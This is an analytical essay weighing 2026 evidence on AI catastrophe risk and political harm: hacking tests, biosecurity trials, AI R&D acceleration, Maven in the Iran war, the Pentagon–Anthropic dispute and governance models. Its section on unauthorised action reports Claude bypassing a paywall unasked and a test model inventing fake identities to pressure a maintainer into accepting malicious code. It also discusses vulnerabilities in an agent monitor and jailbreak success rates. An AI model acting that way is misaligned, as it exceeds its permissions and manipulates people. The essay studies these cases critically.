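The best evidence of a dangerous ability comes from hacking. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports a test on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network built by the institute, a UK government body. Unlike its earlier networks, Zero Energy has no planted weakness. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

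Twelve successes in twelve attempts could be partly luck. If the true success rate were 78%, a perfect score would happen about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the true rate under the test's conditions is probably higher than 78%.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse such work, which makes sense in a test of ability, since a thief who stole the model's weights could do the same. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave the model extra access, and no security team was watching the network. The missing security team matters more than the disabled safeguards, because real defenders would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical attack.

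The security company Irregular reports more modest results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still failed more than 60% of them.

Models are also getting better at breaking codes. In July 2026, Anthropic published improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and that newer standards designed to resist quantum computers do not share them.

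The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so outsiders can't judge how serious the discovery is. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, but that one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice the same day. Both descriptions could be right, because some government secrets have to stay secret for decades, and a rival can store encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later.

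Breaking into networks is still far from killing people on a large scale. In 2017 the NotPetya malware did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate, without causing mass death. An attack that shut down power and water for weeks could be far worse. The hacking results make a very costly disaster more plausible, but they are only indirect evidence of extinction risk.

### Biology

A pathogen could kill far more people than a blackout, but the evidence that AI would help someone make a pathogen is weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, says several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it is much weaker evidence than a network breached in 12 out of 12 attempts. The report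 also says it is difficult to assess how much physical obstacles still hold people back.

AI does very well on problems people can solve at a desk. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who could use language models were about four times as accurate on problems relevant to biosecurity as novices who had only the internet.

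AI has had much less effect on laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The whole workflow was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it, a difference of about one person.

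The trial leaves open the possibility that AI helps in the laboratory. The novices with AI did better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a great help). The models also date from mid-2025, and the trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from expert advice. Repeating the trial with the models of late 2026 would be one of the most useful studies on this question.

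### The speed of AI research

These results would soon be out of date if AI were speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether this is happening. METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

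Using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. On those figures, AI accounts for about 70 percentage points of the 90% increase in pace.

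The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. The index covers well-specified tasks, which may not predict how well AI handles messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the conclusion.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must increase researchers' effective labour by much more than it speeds up progress. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) AI improves through more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate while overall progress doubles, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both experiments and researchers' labour. Cotra's simple model weights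 these equally, so progress on methods rises with the square root of effective labour. A two- to threefold gain would then require four to nine times as much labour, which Cotra raises to about ten because easy ideas run out.

Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure, but such self-reports are unreliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

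Cotra's "naive extrapolation" is that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. The square root in the model dampens this compounding, because doubling researchers' effective labour speeds up progress on methods by only about 40%. Progress will keep accelerating only if each generation of AI raises effective labour faster than new ideas become harder to find. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most for this forecast.

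By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

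The two statements are hard to reconcile fully, though AI could help a company release models more often without making each year's progress larger. The report is better evidence than a remark in an interview because it rests on measurements. Anthropic may also be ahead of its rivals in using AI for research, which would fit METR's lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's result alone can't establish that the whole industry has sped up.

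### Whether anyone would use these abilities

Better tools don't give people a reason to cause a catastrophe. Most criminal hackers want money and most state hackers want secrets or military advantage, and neither group would gain much from the collapse of banks or governments. People who want mass death for its own sake, such as the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, are very rare, and nothing published in 2026 shows that they have become more common. The new evidence is about the cost of attacks. If an attack costs $168 and requires no expertise, more of the people who already want to do harm can attempt one.

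The Hugging Face incident is new evidence about AI systems that act without permission. OpenAI admitted in August that it could have responded to the incident sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to OpenAI, Astra was not involved, so the incident didn't require the company's most capable hacking model.

Bot Mutiny lists other cases that Anthropic has disclosed. In an internal statistics project, Claude bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts from the US state of Georgia, though nobody had asked it to. In a test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm from that test.

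These systems treated a restriction as an obstacle to get around, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. But the Georgia case was a shortcut on an assigned project, which is very far from seizing power. A system that cheats to finish a task may stop when the task is done. Catastrophic loss of control would require systems that keep gathering resources and resisting correction, and these cases don't show that.

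METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk. It adds that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Whether defences would fail

Defences matter more than anything else in Bengio's calculation, and there is less evidence about them than about what AI can do. Most of that evidence concerns the first layer of defence, the model's refusal to help. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten attempts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would get through about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI can restrict a suspicious account before the tenth, but refusals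 alone won't stop a persistent attacker. In the 2026 study of novices working at computers, about nine in ten reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards.

People could also catch a dangerous system by watching what it does. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, as it existed up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. The UK's AI Security Institute also finds that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

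The cryptography discovery is more encouraging because companies that wanted to fix the problem found it first and told the government, and replacement standards already existed. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027. Hospitals and water companies will probably take longer, and other laboratories could find the same weaknesses in the meantime. In August, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported a letter from more than 100 companies warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Many signatories sell AI or security services, which is a reason to check the warning, but the UK institute's results support its main point.

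No test yet covers every defence that would have to fail for a catastrophe to happen. A catastrophic cyberattack would have to get past security teams, backups and manual controls, and a manufactured pandemic would have to spread despite quarantines and vaccines. Tests of AI models measure none of these later defences, so they can show that society needs to rely on them more, but not whether the defences would hold.

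### What experts expect

People often turn to expert opinion when direct evidence is missing. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with safety concepts and their reactions to safety arguments. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Of those surveyed, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

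Only 21% of the experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek things like resources and self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Not knowing about them might make people complacent, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. A survey can't separate the two explanations.

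*Why They Disagree* (2025) studied arguments made on the Lex Fridman podcast. It used several language models to break each side's reasoning into definitions, facts, causal claims and moral values. The two sides differed little in their values. On existential risk, they disagreed mainly about cause and effect, particularly about whether designers can control a complex system or its important behaviour emerges in ways they can't plan. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but the result fits Field's two groups well.

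Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions, have generally been less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Both are far below Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade.

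Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked, and both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The error weakens any low estimate of catastrophe that relied on slow progress, but it isn't evidence of how likely a capable system is to kill people.

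The extinction forecasts are almost impossible to check. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to compare them. If humanity survives, the first will have given that outcome a 90% probability and the second 99.9%, so someone who began with equal confidence in both should favour the second by only 53% to 47%.

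Discussion doesn't close the gap either. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI risk and 11 sceptics. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20% and the sceptics' was about 0.1%, and neither group moved much. The institute also asked which developments by 2030 would change their minds. Learning the answer to one of the best questions it found, whether AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

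The two groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would eventually do severe harm to humanity, such as a major fall in population, and the worried group gave 40%. So much of the dispute is about how soon AI could become that dangerous and whether society would have time to adapt. METR's result is evidence about the speed of AI research, so it bears directly on this dispute even with its wide margin of error.

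### Which steps have become stronger

The case for catastrophe has become stronger since 2025, mainly because of evidence about what AI can do and how fast it is improving. It is now reasonable to expect that AI could carry out serious cyberattacks with little human help, and at least one leading company seems to be using AI to speed up its AI development. The Hugging Face incident also makes it harder to dismiss the idea that AI systems will act against people's intentions outside a laboratory.

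The remaining steps still depend largely on argument. There is no good evidence that AI can guide a novice from start to finish in making a working pathogen, that today's systems seek lasting power, or that society's later defences would all fail. The evidence supports urgent preparation for a cyber disaster much better than it supports any particular probability of extinction. Nobody has derived a 10% chance of extinction within ten years from the tests. That estimate could be right, but someone who accepts every test result could reasonably choose a far lower one.

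## What AI has already done in war, surveillance and politics

People who put political harm first can cite events that have already happened, while people who fear catastrophe mostly can't. But an event is evidence about AI only if AI affected it. It also matters whether anyone can still repair the harm.

### Maven and the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). They had help from the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar data and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. It supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, according to Reuters, cited in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026). The Pentagon gave the system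 permanent status in March, and by September more than 100,000 personnel were using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though each target probably got more attention than that, because many teams work at once and planners prepare some targets before a war. But software can speed up the search for targets without speeding up the checks. If a careful check takes an analyst four hours, a thousand targets require 500 analysts working eight hours each. If the number of targets grows tenfold and the number of analysts stays the same, each target gets a tenth of the attention. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that military operators have very little time to review targets and that "mistakes will be made".

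Bombing on this scale predates AI. In March 2003 the US-led coalition flew about 1,700 sorties against Iraq in a single day. The biggest change is in the number of people such a campaign requires. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes an American army unit that used Maven in exercises, where about 20 people did targeting work comparable to that of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Exercises are easier than war, but even a much smaller reduction in staff would matter.

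The speed hasn't brought victory. By July, the American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that few targets were left on the list, but Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders mistook the number of strikes for strategic success.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026). President Trump blamed Iran, but by 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

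Most accounts agree that the Americans used old information in the Minab school strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for preparing targets. If this is right, the software flagged the problem but officials went ahead anyway.

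Bloomberg gave AI a larger role in the strike. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review told its reporters that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats this, but its headline is much stronger than the finding. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September. Petraeus and Bloomberg could both be right, because a program can recommend an outdated target and a person can approve it without checking.

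A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. It found that the Americans had aimed at the school building itself and had not hit it by accident while attacking a military site next door. The mission saw reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) describes the school as intentionally targeted, but someone can target a building intentionally while wrongly believing that soldiers use it. The finding is therefore compatible with the explanation about old data, though bad data doesn't excuse a failure to check.

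The Pentagon could settle much of this but had still not released its findings by 26 November. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that the investigating officer submitted a first report in April and that Central Command, which ran the war, has held on to it. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the military finished the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week, but leaders delayed ordering the third, a standard review of the intelligence, for months. The UN mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

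Nobody outside the Pentagon can therefore say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Such mistakes also happen without AI. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on protecting civilians, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody checked, and that AI which copies existing practice can speed up that kind of error. The evidence supports calling AI a possible contributor to the strike, but not the cause.

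Although the deaths are irreversible, the practices that led to them can be changed. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for software features that protect civilians and so don't get them. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new emphasis on civilian protection, so customers may soon be able to buy such features.

Less is known about the role of Anthropic's Claude. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. No public document shows whether anyone used it on the Minab site. The military may have records but hasn't published any, and Anthropic can't find out on its own because it can't see what the military asks Claude. Dario Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know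 if Claude was used*.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The day before the strike, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon got six months to phase it out, so Claude was still available to the military when the war began.

The Pentagon and Anthropic began quarrelling in autumn 2025 because the Pentagon wanted the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) bases its account of the dispute on emails, contracts and sworn statements. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them. If it refused, he threatened to declare it a "supply chain risk",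 a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or to use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each restriction. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He wrote that they might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI wasn't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person.

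He objected to mass surveillance on principle. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One record reveals little, and until recently nobody had the staff to combine millions of them. AI can assemble them automatically into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore still allow the surveillance he objected to.

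After Anthropic refused, Hegseth applied the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. District Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that this was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She found that the Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum, and that Anthropic could not change or shut down a model once the military had it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries wrote to Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

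Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably do so.

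The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Judge Lin agreed it was free to do, but a poor reason to stop thousands of other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

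None of the documents shows that the military had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to run fully autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two limits had never hindered the military. The dispute is therefore evidence that a democratic government wanted the freedom to do these things and punished a company that objected, but not that it has done them. It also shows that a supplier's refusal can achieve little. The limits were only written terms that Anthropic couldn't enforce technically, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A law against buying Americans' data without a warrant would bind the government whichever company it used.

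### State surveillance

Iran's government uses surveillance to enforce its rule that women cover their hair. In March 2025, the UN mission that later investigated Minab reported that the authorities had installed facial recognition at the entrance of a Tehran university and flown drones over public places. They also ran a phone app called Nazer, through which police and approved members of the public could report a woman in a car by its number plate. AI's contribution varied widely, since facial recognition can identify women without an informant, while the app depended on people willing to report strangers.

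The best measurement of what AI adds to repression comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, compared local protests with police purchases of facial recognition. Local governments bought more of it after unrest, and the purchases reduced later protests. The data predate today's language models, and evidence from one country can't show how well the method would work elsewhere. Newer evidence is more fragmentary. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned an account, probably linked to a Chinese government body, whose user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system for tracking the travel of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The request is evidence of intent, but it doesn't show whether anyone built the system.

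Police in democracies use similar technology. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 its live facial recognition cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and led to 962 arrests. The cameras produced ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. Ten alerts are too few to measure bias precisely, and the error rate per face is tiny. But the political objection applies even to an accurate system, because accuracy would make it easier for a government to identify everyone at a protest.

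Careless use of AI can do serious harm even when the number of victims is small. In *Arrested by AI* (2025), The Washington Post identified at least eight Americans whom police had wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match. Officers had often skipped basic checks such as looking for an alibi. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. The US government is also buying larger systems, and in April 2025 its immigration enforcement agency agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, software meant to help select people for deportation and track who leaves. Nobody has published a reliable count of the people officials have wrongly detained because of such systems.

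A wrongly arrested American can hire a lawyer and talk to a newspaper, and Parliament could ban London's cameras. An Iranian woman has much less recourse against similar software. A democracy that installs these systems is therefore assuming that its courts, elections and free press will survive.

### Influence campaigns

AI can persuade people who agree to talk to it. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), Americans discussed the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that supported one candidate. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain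 and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

An actual campaign first has to get people's attention, which the researchers could take for granted. Two campaigns that OpenAI described in October 2026 had uneven results. The Record reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI banned accounts behind both. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media drew little attention.

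The Russian campaign did best where it combined AI with old methods such as a front organisation and forgery. AI made the writing cheaper, but the staff and the local presence still cost money. An official denial shows that a claim reached people but doesn't show that they believed it, and OpenAI did not show that either campaign changed a vote or a policy. OpenAI sees only activity on its own services, so its reports miss operators who run open-weight models on their own computers, and the record may consist mostly of the less careful campaigns.

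### Who controls the leading developers

A few people control most of the companies that build the strongest models. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta but owns a much smaller share of the stock. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Elon Musk controls xAI, and a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board.

Anthropic described how control of the company is divided when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, as Fortune explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold it through a company of their own. Each founder has pledged to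 give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing any of this power. The power ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The arrangement would, by design, make Anthropic's founders much harder to overrule than the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Shareholders couldn't stop them from delaying a dangerous model, even at great cost, or from releasing one. The trust could restrain the founders through the board, and its power has no end date, though amendments to the rules could change that power.

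The evidence is conclusive that a few people run the leading AI companies, but running a company does not give them control of a country. There is much less evidence that outsiders can no longer check them. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which suggests that the state can still constrain it, and rivals can also take its customers. The larger danger may be an alliance in which a government and its AI suppliers stop checking each other.

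### Human blame and lasting harm

People made the important decisions in all these cases. They started the war, approved the targets, ignored the warnings and forged the documents, and armies and secret police did such things long before AI. Those people are responsible, but AI can still have made a difference, because it changes how much the same people can do. Suppose an air force makes one terrible mistake in every 1,000 strikes and carries out 1,000 strikes a month. If AI halves the error rate but allows 10,000 strikes a month, the number of such mistakes rises from one to five a month, and more civilians die even though a person approves every strike.

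A government with good AI would also need far fewer people for surveillance. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 people in the country, and they still couldn't read or listen to everything. The worry about AI-enabled coups is based on the same reduction in staff, since replacing 2,000 people with 20 removes most of those who might refuse an order.

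Political harm is therefore the better documented danger, in that it has named victims and a chain of human decisions behind it. It isn't necessarily the larger danger, since a manufactured pandemic could kill more people in a day than everything described here. The documentation is also uneven. The deaths in Minab are certain, but AI's share in causing them is unknown, and the effect of AI propaganda on elections is mostly unmeasured.

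These abuses also don't show that an inescapable dystopia is coming, at least in the United States. A judge ruled against the president, reporters uncovered the wrongful arrests, and Trump acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to his party's defeats in the November elections. A regime of total control would allow none of this. But Americans voted without seeing the Pentagon's report on Minab, even though a draft had been finished about six months earlier.

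## Whether catastrophe can be prevented without oppressive control

The US government would have to enforce any American limits on AI. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, so anyone who proposes strict limits should consider what hostile officials could do with them. Suleyman, Harris and Bostrom all recognised this risk. A safe course exists only if some set of measures makes catastrophe unlikely without being likely to lead to dystopia, meaning a future order of total control.

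### Why moderate control can be the worst choice

A simple model shows when a course halfway between no control and total control is safe and when it backfires. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

Let c be the strictness of control over AI, from 0 for none to 1 for total control. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.20(1 − c)² and the chance of dystopia is 0.20c². If only one of them can happen, the total risk is their sum. It is 20% at either extreme, but at c = 0.5 each risk is 5% and the total is 10%. Under these assumptions, light controls remove most of the risk of catastrophe, and only very strict ones create a large risk of dystopia.

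Suppose instead that the chance of catastrophe is 0.20(1 − c²) and the chance of dystopia is 0.20(1 − (1 − c)²). The total is still 20% when c is 0 or 1, but at c = 0.5 each risk is 15% and the total is 30%. Moderate control is now the worst choice because it leaves most of the danger of catastrophe in place and gives a tyrant most of the tools needed.

| Strictness of control (c) | Total risk if light controls work well | Total risk if only near-total control works |
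|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

How much control is needed to prevent a catastrophe depends on the danger. Checking who orders synthetic DNA could stop many amateurs without restricting anyone's freedom much. But if any laboratory could make a deadly virus from ordinary supplies, a government that monitored half of them would already have much of a police state, and the virus could still come from a laboratory it wasn't monitoring.

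The model's main flaw is that it treats control only as a matter of strictness, when some measures lower one risk without raising the other and a few lower both. Finding such measures matters more than finding the midpoint. Suppose that light controls work well and that independent courts halve the chance of dystopia at every level of strictness. The total risk is then lowest at about c = 0.67, where it is 6.7% instead of 10%. A country with better checks on its government can therefore set stricter limits on AI. If only near-total control works, halving both risks would cut the total at the midpoint from 30% to 15%, which is lower than the original total at either extreme.

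### How long a safe course has to last

A constant yearly risk of 1% leaves only about a 37% chance of avoiding disaster for 100 years. If the risk instead starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on, all the yearly risks add up to only 10%, and the chance of avoiding disaster is about 90% however many years pass. But the risk has to fall quickly. If it fell by only a hundredth each year, the chance of avoiding disaster forever would be about 37%.

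This favours measures that improve with time. Software engineers can keep repairing old flaws, and a faster way to make vaccines helps against every later disease. Controls that rely on something being expensive weaken as its price falls.

Powers over people carry a different risk, because any election may bring in someone who abuses them. If each new government had a 2% chance of turning such a power into a permanent tyranny, a country with 25 governments over a century would have about a 40% chance of ending up under one.

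### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty depends on a contested balance between the power of the state and the power of civil society. This is a better picture than a single scale of state control. They call a state that dominates society a "Despotic Leviathan" and a state too weak to enforce its laws an "Absent Leviathan". The corridor lies between the two, where a capable state faces a society strong enough to restrain it. Songhori (2026) writes in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* that the corridor widens as both powers grow, because liberty is easier to sustain when both are strong.

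Songhori had language models score the power of the state and of society in twelve countries, from 0 to 10, for each decade. For the most recent period, one model gave India 8.5 for its state and 8.0 for its society, and gave Lebanon 1.9 and 4.8. India's state is far stronger, yet India is inside the corridor and Lebanon is below it. Chile left the corridor with the coup of 1973 and moved back towards it after 1990. The scores only illustrate the theory. For most countries, decade-to-decade changes in the state scores had almost no correlation with an established expert index.

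The corridor differs from a midpoint because the government and those who check it can both be very powerful at once. A government might need a large new power to inspect AI companies, but the country could stay free if courts, journalists and local governments became better at checking how officials used it.

In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They think AGI could push a free society out of the corridor on either side. A state could use AGI for surveillance and become despotic, or private groups could gain so much power from it that the state loses its legitimacy and can no longer govern. They look for these dangers in individual officials' decisions, the organisation of agencies, and democratic processes such as elections. In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock adds that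 a government can adopt AI too slowly, so that criminals outmanoeuvre it, or too fast, before it has safeguards against abuse.

Bullock and colleagues recommend technical safeguards, adaptable regulation, and institutions in which people keep meaningful oversight. These aims are sensible but too general to settle whether a particular power would push a country out of the corridor.

History may also make returning to the corridor look easier than it would be with advanced AI. Chile's dictator, Augusto Pinochet, lost a referendum in 1988, and other commanders refused to help him overturn the result. A regime whose soldiers were machines might never face such a refusal. Like Harris's two axes, the corridor describes power among people, so it doesn't cover an AI system that had escaped everyone's control, which would be neither state nor society.

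### What particular measures do to both risks

A measure that prevents catastrophe under a good government can help a bad one oppress people. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each of seven measures would prevent catastrophe and how easily a government could abuse it.

| Measure | How it could help prevent catastrophe | How a bad government could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls and monitoring of large data centres | Slows rivals and reveals large training runs | Starve disfavoured companies of chips, or extend the monitoring to small users |
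| Outside testing | Finds dangers before release | Choose testers who favour its friends |
| Power to block training | Stops a dangerous model before it exists | Punish critics or demand favours |
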